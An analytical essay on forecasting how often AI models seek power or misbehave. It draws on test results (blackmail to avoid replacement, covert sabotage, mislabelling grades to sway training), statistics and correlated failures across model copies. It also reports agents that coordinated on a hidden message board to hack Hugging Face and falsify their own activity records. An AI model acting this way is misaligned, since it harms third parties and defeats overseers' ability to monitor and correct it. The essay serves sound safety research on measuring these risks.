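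An older test may match the definition most closely. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models harmless business goals in fictional companies, then threatened to replace the models or changed the company's direction to conflict with those goals. At least some models from every developer resorted to behaviour such as blackmail when it was their only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Trying to avoid replacement is almost by definition an effort to keep power. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

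Power-seeking can also be separated from other misbehaviour by looking at what the model obtains. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, do this with the incidents Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. They class searching for login details and expanding its own permissions as "unauthorized resource acquisition", and shutting down more computing jobs than a user had asked for as a goal applied too broadly. By Carlsmith's definition, the first category could be power-seeking, while the second looks more like recklessness.

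The rate can vary widely depending on which actions a forecaster counts as power-seeking. In AISI's July tests, most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The rate for Mythos 5 is about 2 per cent (one run in 43) if only that effort counts, and 21 per cent if all nine runs with unsanctioned actions count.

The table lists the main rates. The rows on grading, the fictional laboratory and the founder come from Lynch and colleagues, and the rest come from AISI. A dash means the source published the rate as a percentage without the number of trials.

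| Context and behaviour | Trials | Rate | Power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading refusals, told that accurate labels would discourage them: wrong label (Mythos Preview) | 90 | 86% | Arguably, as an attempt to influence training |
| The same, with the consequence reversed | 90 | 17% | Unclear, partly confusion |
| Overruled objection in a laboratory: covert sabotage (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 20 | 55% | Probably |
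| The same (Kimi K2.6) | 20 | 5% | Probably |
| The same (ten other models) | 200 | 0% | None observed |
| Overruled objection: open intervention (the same ten models) | 200 | 35% | Weak case |
| Founder hiding a payment: tampering with records (13 models) | 20 each | 0–100% | No |
| Safety research: unprompted sabotage (four Claude models) | 297 scenarios | 0% | None observed |
| Safety research with sabotage under way: continuing it (Mythos Preview) | – | 7% | Arguably |
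| Cybersecurity challenge with internet access: unsanctioned action (Mythos 5) | 43 | 21% | In the most serious case |
| The same (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 35 | 3% | Unclear |
| Simulated cybersecurity test: completed out-of-scope attack (GPT-6 Astra) | – | 29.2% | Probably |
| The same (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – | 6.3% | Probably |
| Cybersecurity tests: attempted cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – | 12.6% | Only if it gains access or resources |

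### How often do these situations arise?

None of these rates measures how often a model would face the same situation in real use. Suppose an AI company gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a million research tasks a year. If one task in a million resembles the overruled objection in the fictional laboratory, a 55 per cent rate implies about one act of covert sabotage every two years. If one in 1,000 does, the same rate implies about 550 acts a year.

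Evidence from outside these tests doesn't supply the missing number either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model performs misaligned actions "on rare occasions". OpenAI's simulation with Codex tasks is closer to ordinary work than most tests, but a finding that one model received half as many flags as another doesn't show how often either model misbehaves.

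Anthropic has also searched its records for cases in which a model reached the real internet when it shouldn't have. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had been wrongly connected to the internet after being told it was in a simulation. The overall rate, about one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, is a poor guide to any particular task, because the rate must have been much higher in those tests and lower in the other transcripts.

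The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 18,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and found nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or behaved deceptively (*AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). That is about 4 per cent of the transcripts, but people are more likely to post a conversation when something strange happens in it. The number of credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, which could reflect worse behaviour, heavier use or more interest in posting about it.

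These reports do show that such behaviour occurs outside tests. In an example from Lynch and colleagues, a volunteer rejected an AI agent's proposed change to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. Estimating a rate from cases like this would also require counting the times an agent had its work rejected and didn't respond this way. A company could do that for its own agents by searching its logs for all rejected work and overruled objections, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards.

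## Can rare misbehaviour be estimated before a system is deployed?

Once people are using a model, a company can check its logs to see how often the model misbehaved. But the company needs an estimate before it decides whether to release the model, and often all it has is a series of tests in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose a model behaves well in *N* independent tests on inputs drawn at random from one context. If it misbehaves at rate *p* in that context, the chance of it passing every test is about e^(−*Np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *Np* is about 3. Testers can therefore rule out misbehaviour rates above about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates.

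If a model shows no misbehaviour in 200 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. With 20 such runs, the number each model had in the fictional laboratory, the rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million runs without misbehaviour.

Carlsmith's yes-or-no standard requires far more testing. A system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting it over a billion inputs only if it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 20 billion. Establishing a rate that low would take nearly 60 billion tests without misbehaviour, or almost 60 times as many inputs as users will send.

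### A billion hours without a failure

Software engineers encountered this limit long before language models. A well-known requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets the requirement.

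Their argument starts from a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing. If the testers began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the testers must first watch it run without failing for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years. By the same formula, a model that has passed a million tests has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of handling the next billion inputs without failing.

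Testers can reach a higher figure by starting with a more favourable opinion, for instance that the rate is probably zero, but then most of their confidence comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. They essentially have to believe the system has that chance before they begin.

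The usual grounds for such a belief are weak. One is the development method's record. If the method has produced a reliable enough program *n* times out of *n*, and the testers again started with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so ten successes leave a one-in-12 chance of failure. Another is a safety margin. Engineers can make a mechanical part stronger than it needs to be and trust it under normal loads, but software fails on particular combinations of events, not because a load is too heavy.

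Correcting faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a model whenever testers catch it misbehaving might likewise remove the common failures quickly but leave rare ones.

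These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use. Engineers call the mix of inputs that software receives in service its *operational profile*, and test cases have to be statistically representative of it. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

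One option is to limit the harm a failure can cause, so that nobody has to prove that failures are extremely rare. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry said that assessors should never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### How likely is one query to go wrong?

A language model normally picks its words at random, according to probabilities that it calculates. If testers send it the same query 10,000 times, they may get one harmful answer, even though the first hundred were fine. The probabilities give testers more information than they get from ordinary software, where they learn only whether a run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

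They call the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. The average of this over all the queries in a context is the model's rate there. For a set of *n* queries, they define three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50 per cent.
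- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each query once. It is the formula for at least one failure, with a separate probability for each query.

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is only 0.01 per cent and no query comes near the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent. The aggregate risk would also be 63 per cent if one query had a 63 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest had none, but developers could then remove the whole risk by finding that query and fixing the model's response to it.

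### Extending a line beyond the data

A company might be able to test 1,000 queries when it wants to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fill the gap as follows:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. They convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
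4. They extend the line to the share they care about, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this kind of plot. They give some theoretical reasons for this choice, but its main support is the accuracy of the forecasts.

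An invented example with two points instead of ten illustrates how to extrapolate along the line. Suppose the top 1 per cent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 per cent have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and along a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries goes up tenfold. It is about −2.7 for the top 0.01 per cent and −1.8 for the top 0.001 per cent. The worst of 100,000 queries therefore has a forecast elicitation probability of about 1.7 per cent, compared with around 0.01 per cent for the worst of 1,000 test queries.

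### From 900 queries to 90,000

Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

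Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method was also compared with a simpler one, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries rather than just the top ten. The table converts the average errors, reported on a logarithmic scale, into factors. A factor of 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

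| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 50 | 240 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line is clearly better, but the first row is less reassuring than the 86 per cent. Jones and colleagues also say that 72 per cent of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If these are the same forecasts whose average error was a factor of 50, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method tends to overestimate the worst-query risk, which is the less dangerous mistake when a company is deciding whether to release a model. It underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases,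 compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method.

The last two rows come from a separate experiment that is closer to Carlsmith's subject. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model to make it, say, a legal or medical assistant. With each prompt in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question gave the model a choice between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies from the ground up.

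Only the system prompt varied, while the model and the questions stayed the same, so the experiment is a direct study of input-dependent misalignment. The researchers took sets of prompts on which the model had never favoured the misaligned answer and used them to forecast how often other prompts would make it do so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. However, the two methods did about equally well at forecasting the worst prompt when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time.

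Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. Carlsmith's definition requires active effort, and a stated preference for writing policy doesn't meet that requirement. The experiment is evidence that developers can forecast how a tendency varies across prompts, but it doesn't measure how often a model attempts to gain power.

The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending a line fitted to ten points across a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would have required millions or billions of queries.

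### Making failures more common on purpose

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can express the same harmful content in countless ways, and estimating the chance that it produces any of them takes many samples. Researchers can get by with fewer samples by using *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If the change makes an outcome 1,000 times as likely, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one.

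Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on a small scale in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, before Jones and colleagues made their forecasts. They used models with only one, two or four layers and estimated how often random text would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. To find the correct probabilities, they ran about four billion random inputs for each kind of text. They then tested each estimation method on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing it only about 65,000 model runs.

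Importance sampling beat a second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if a search can find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work where the search finds nothing.

A successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), applies importance sampling to larger models and realistic requests. It first shows that sampling one answer per request can greatly understate how many requests can produce a harmful answer. The researchers sent models 313 harmful requests and counted how many produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the share was 1.6 per cent with one answer per request and 74 per cent with 10,000.

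They then altered each model's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A rate measured for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another, as Littlewood and Strigini would expect of software.

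Altering a model in this way requires access to its internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need such access and applies it to 12 models, two of them frontier models. The method estimates how likely a model is to use excessive computing resources on prompts drawn from a distribution the researchers specify, which may not match the prompts of real users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) covers AI agents, but estimates the probability of a failure on one fixed input at a time. Estimating power-seeking would also require knowing how often agents receive inputs like that one.

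### When deployment differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Much of the danger may come from those differences.

Deployment brings contexts that no test contained. Suppose a model seeks power on half the inputs from one context and on no others. If one test input in a billion comes from this context, the model's overall rate is one in two billion, and a million tests will almost certainly miss the behaviour. If a new product then makes the context a thousandth of all inputs, the rate rises to one in 2,000, although the model hasn't changed. Extrapolating from the test results wouldn't have predicted this, because the extrapolation covers only more extreme versions of the tested queries, not different kinds of query. People can also cause such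 a shift deliberately, by searching for inputs that make a model fail and then sending them.

Measuring a separate rate for each context helps with part of this problem. Testers can then recalculate the overall rate when a troublesome context becomes more common, but only if they thought to test that context.

The other difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easy conventional tests are to recognise in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. They showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copy classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious cues, such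 as exam-style questions.

In 27 per cent of tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme against its developers, its written reasoning also mentioned, without prompting, that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The reasoning discussed how people were overseeing the model in 62 per cent of those tests, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

These figures are good evidence that the model can tell tests from real use, but much weaker evidence that it acts differently as a result. However, an automated judge concluded that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. To establish the effect, researchers would need to change only the cues and see whether the behaviour changed.

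If a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 10,000 of a million clean tests are evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour then rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. The measured rate could also be too high, since a model that believes it is in a simulation might attack systems it would leave alone if it knew they were real. Testers therefore can't assume they know whether a rate from an obvious test is too low or too high.

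### Tests drawn from real conversations

Testing a new model on what people actually send is an obvious remedy for both problems. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing OpenAI model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. They had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts. Altogether they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

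The forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which it collects from past conversations that went wrong, were correct in seven of the 13.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, though among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it did better in eight.

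The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Changes in what users were asking mattered less, and without the environment differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That smaller error is encouraging for routine upgrades from one chatbot to the next, but they warn against assuming similar accuracy for a model with substantially new capabilities.

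The copy of GPT-5.2 also classified simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.1 per cent for simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent for real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their work depends on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of these outside systems, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. When a model was given a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The imitating model had access to the original records, a copy of the code and other aids. Without them, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

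Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. Power-seeking isn't among the paper's 19 categories, but it would probably also arise mostly in agents' work, where the public data is least reliable.

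The 3/*N* bound applies even if the simulated conversations are perfect copies of real ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which is importance sampling again.

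### Three thousand tests or 60 billion

The amount of testing needed depends on what the testers are trying to show. Showing that a system will probably never seek power in the billion tasks given to Systems A and B would take nearly 60 billion tests with no power-seeking attempt. But 3,000 such tests on sensitive tasks would put the system's rate of attempts on those tasks below 0.1 per cent. If there are 10,000 sensitive tasks, and each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe from them would also be below 0.1 per cent. Another 3,000 tests without an attempt on ordinary tasks, where an attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in catastrophe, would limit the risk from those tasks to 0.1 per cent as well. System B, which seeks power in one sensitive task out of ten, would have only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 of the sensitive tests.

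A company can estimate rare misbehaviour before deployment today, provided the tests are realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in real work. It can also estimate exposure from its records for existing uses. For a new product, it has to judge what customers will do with it.

The calculation also depends on the stakes, which are still almost entirely a matter of judgement. If an attempt during a sensitive task had a one-in-100 chance of ending in catastrophe instead of one in 10,000, the company would need 300,000 clean tests of those tasks to establish the same limit. The company can't find out which figure is right by counting how often the model makes an attempt, because the chance of catastrophe depends on what the model could do with the access it gained and whether people could stop it.

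## What if failures are not independent?

Those 3,000 tests put an upper limit on the estimated risk only if each one is separate evidence. Most of the calculations so far also assume that failures are independent, so that one copy of a model misbehaving doesn't make others more likely to. That is doubtful, since copies of a model have the same weights and often share instructions and files. Multiplying a rate by exposure still gives the right expected number of failures, but it doesn't show whether they will happen one at a time or all at once.

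Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a probability of 0.001 of trying to seek power on a given day. The copies might fail independently, or they might be linked so that either all fail or none do. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, but the distribution of failures is very different.

| | Independent copies | Linked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
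| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

By Carlsmith's yes-or-no test, the linked copies look much better, because they have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through the day without any of them seeking power. The independent copies have only a 37 per cent chance, but they have no real chance of mass failure, while the linked copies do.

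How much this matters depends on what a mass failure could do that a single failure couldn't. If each attempt has its own one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, both groups pose a risk of about one in 10,000 a day. If a catastrophe requires 500 copies to act at once, the independent copies pose practically no risk, while the linked copies pose a risk of up to one in 1,000. An estimate that assigns fixed stakes to each attempt can't capture this difference.

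Links between copies also make tests less informative. If the company tests 1,000 linked copies on each of three days and sees no misbehaviour, it has 3,000 clean results, but only three are independent. At 95 per cent confidence, these rule out only daily failure rates above 63 per cent.

### Two pumps with a shared fault

Reliability engineers call this problem *common-cause failure*. A single cause, such as a design fault, disables several components together. Safety systems often include spare components so that one failure won't disable the whole system. In nuclear plants, common causes are the main reason that systems with such spares are unavailable.

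Suppose a plant has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. In the beta-factor model, a standard approach, engineers assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that disable the whole group. If β is 10 per cent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared cause disables both pumps. Losing both is then about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

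If β were 10 per cent, then each day the 1,000 copies would have about 0.9 independent failures and a one-in-10,000 chance of all failing together. If a catastrophe would require hundreds of copies to fail at once, nearly all the risk comes from that one-in-10,000 chance, so a forecaster needs to estimate β as well as the failure rate.

Analysts decide which components belong in the same group by looking for similarities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes such a group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment and that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. Copies of a model fit this description better than pumps do, because the copies have exactly the same weights, while even pumps from the same factory differ slightly.

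Safeguards may also fail along with the models they check. If a company uses one copy of a model to check the work of others, whatever makes the others misbehave might affect the checker too. Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, review proposed changes to its shared code. That should make the reviewer's failures less correlated with those of Mythos Preview, although both models come from the same developer.

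### What links one copy to another

Sharing weights makes copies fail at the same time only if their inputs also contain the same trigger. Suppose that on one day in 500, a software update temporarily adds a phrase to every copy's instructions, and the phrase gives each copy a 50 per cent chance of seeking power that day. The average rate is still 0.001 per copy per day, but about 500 of the 1,000 copies fail on the day of the update and none fail on the other 499 days.

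Copies can also affect each other through shared files and messages. In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. So if one copy sabotaged a project, it could raise the rate of sabotage for every copy that worked on it afterwards.

One copy might also instruct or persuade others to misbehave. The spread then depends on how many further copies each misbehaving copy draws in on average, which is equivalent to *R* in epidemiology. If *R* is below 1, each initial failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) failures in total, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, misbehaviour can spread to most of the copies within reach. A low initial rate then makes an outbreak less likely to start, but doesn't limit its size.

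### Could rare misalignment become consistent?

Redwood Research's May 2026 post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment could spread between copies of a model during deployment. Companies usually assess a model's alignment before they deploy it. A model might pass with largely good motives, then adopt a misaligned goal in a situation that arises only in deployment, such as an especially ambitious real-world task. If copies with this goal passed it on, most copies might end up working against the company.

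Redwood Research is concerned mainly because a copy with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to spread that goal to other copies, since success is more likely with more copies working towards it. This route also takes less skill than hiding stable misaligned goals throughout training and testing, because the goal doesn't exist yet during testing.

Redwood Research argues that even if current models respond only to the input in front of them, one copy may be able to change how another behaves by changing that input. Copies might pick up behaviour from each other's work in shared code, or from posts on the internet. A copy running without the company's knowledge might alter the instructions or memory files that other copies receive.

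The post's real-world example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Redwood Research treats this as a character trait that spread during deployment. The example shows that strange behaviour can become common after release. It is weaker evidence that a goal can spread itself, because copies reading the same posts could have gone wrong separately, and nothing suggests that one copy was trying to recruit others. The behaviour was also visible to anyone on X.

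Redwood Research thinks spread during deployment is the most plausible way for current models to become consistently misaligned. It still considers this "quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects the risk to rise as models improve and as companies give them longer-lasting memory and access to more of each other's work.

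Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview lists several limits on this kind of spread. A copy that encountered a trigger for misaligned behaviour and tried to pass it on would have to use code, internal messages or posts that it asked staff to make. Automated monitors or employees may read this text, and recent models struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors can't decode. If the information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic thinks at least one person would probably come across it. It also expects that a first attempt would probably either fail to spread far enough or produce misbehaviour that was easy to detect.

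Agents could also influence each other on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic considers this risk low because few customers have access to the model, and any misbehaviour that came back into the company would face the usual oversight. It says these limits reduce the risk from attacks that take days and from damage that people can repair, so they would help less against a quick attack that does irreversible damage.

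Redwood Research agrees with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, but argues that it relies on weaknesses in the model that will probably disappear soon. Anthropic accepts that copies planning through unmonitored channels might find ways around its security, but dismisses the possibility because such planning seems to require more care and strategic competence than the model usually displays. Redwood Research also criticizes Anthropic's overall risk assessment for never mentioning spread, and suggests treating it as a separate pathway to harm.

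In Redwood Research's view, a clean record wouldn't adequately replace this argument. If spreading a goal takes a certain level of skill, the fact that earlier models never did it is weak evidence about the first model that can. There might also be no warning from failed attempts, because a misaligned copy might not try without a good opportunity.

This reply is stronger against some of Anthropic's limits than others. A more capable model could write messages that are harder to spot. But hundreds of misbehaving copies would still give people hundreds of chances to notice something, if the spread was slow enough and people acted on what they saw.

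### Seven hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about both of those conditions. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they turned a piece of shared software into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

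These agents clearly didn't fail independently. The share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours, after one agent confirmed a way to get data out of Hugging Face. If agents had joined at different times for unrelated reasons, the share would have risen gradually.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from agents influencing each other, because they also had nearly identical weights and faced similar problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though that set made up only 22 per cent of the test. Apparently impossible tasks therefore look like a shared trigger.

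The agents also reinvented the message board. OpenAI had wiped an earlier one on 6 July, but agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the next runs starting. METR found that the agent that set up the main board didn't know others had started a different one about five hours earlier. The behaviour therefore came back without old messages to pass it on.

Agents also influenced one another. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions and shared the technique. METR found it in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always in small tests. Most of the agents that used it would probably not have worked it out alone.

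METR also had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping other agents, while 97 sought information about how the test was scored. METR didn't check these labels in detail. To measure how much the messages added, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board.

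The figure of 700 can't be used as a rate either, because it is 58 per cent of the agents that used the board but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. An estimate of how often mass failures happen should count the incident as one event, not 700.

It also isn't an example of a lasting misaligned goal spreading, as Redwood Research fears. The agents gained passwords and access to another company's servers, which fits Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, but they did so mostly to pass a test. Some went further and risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

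Running more copies of a model adds little protection if they all have the same reluctance to raise the alarm. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none did would have been about one in 170,000. METR found a handful of agents that considered reporting what was happening, and none that tried. OpenAI quotes a few that refused to take part in the attack, so the agents didn't all behave the same way.

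### When small failures prompt correction

Failures can also make later failures less likely. Carlsmith gives a 35 per cent chance that premise 4 is false, partly because he expects people to learn from warning shots. Such learning works best when failures are independent. The 1,000 independent copies have a 99 per cent chance of at least one failure within five days, and the failures usually come in ones and twos. The linked copies have only a 0.5 per cent chance of any failure in that time, but the first one involves all 1,000.

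When Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably detect attacks by Mythos Preview, it relies on the model's decisions to attack being roughly independent for the most common risks. Under this assumption, if the model has many opportunities to attack, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it attacks either never or at least twice, even at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. Repeated attacks give reviewers more chances to notice. If the decisions were linked, attacks would also come in large numbers, but if they all came within an hour, monitors that review work afterwards might find them too late to prevent most of them.

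People also have to act on what they notice. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI blocked a known security hole, wiped the board and restarted its tests. It began shutting the tests down only on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sign.

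OpenAI did much more after the attack. It took the research model out of use, delayed training runs, extended its monitoring and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident supports Carlsmith's expectation that companies respond to alarming failures, but it is a reason not to count on adequate responses to small ones. One of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

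### A race between spread and correction

An estimate can include both effects if the rate changes over time. Suppose one of the 1,000 copies starts misbehaving, and the number of misbehaving copies then doubles at regular intervals. After *t* doublings, the share of copies misbehaving is

*p_t* = 0.001 × 2ᵗ,

which reaches 100 per cent after about ten doublings. Suppose also that for each day a copy misbehaves, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone notices and shuts all the copies down, after which *p_t* is zero.

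If the number of misbehaving copies doubles daily, they spend a combined 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 days misbehaving before every copy is doing so. The chance that nobody stops them is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 0.003 per cent. Faster spread leaves less time for anyone to notice.

| Time to double | Time until all copies misbehave | Total days of misbehaviour before then | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
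| 1 day | 10 days | 1,023 | 0.003% |
| 6 hours | 2.5 days | 256 | 8% |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 43 | 65% |

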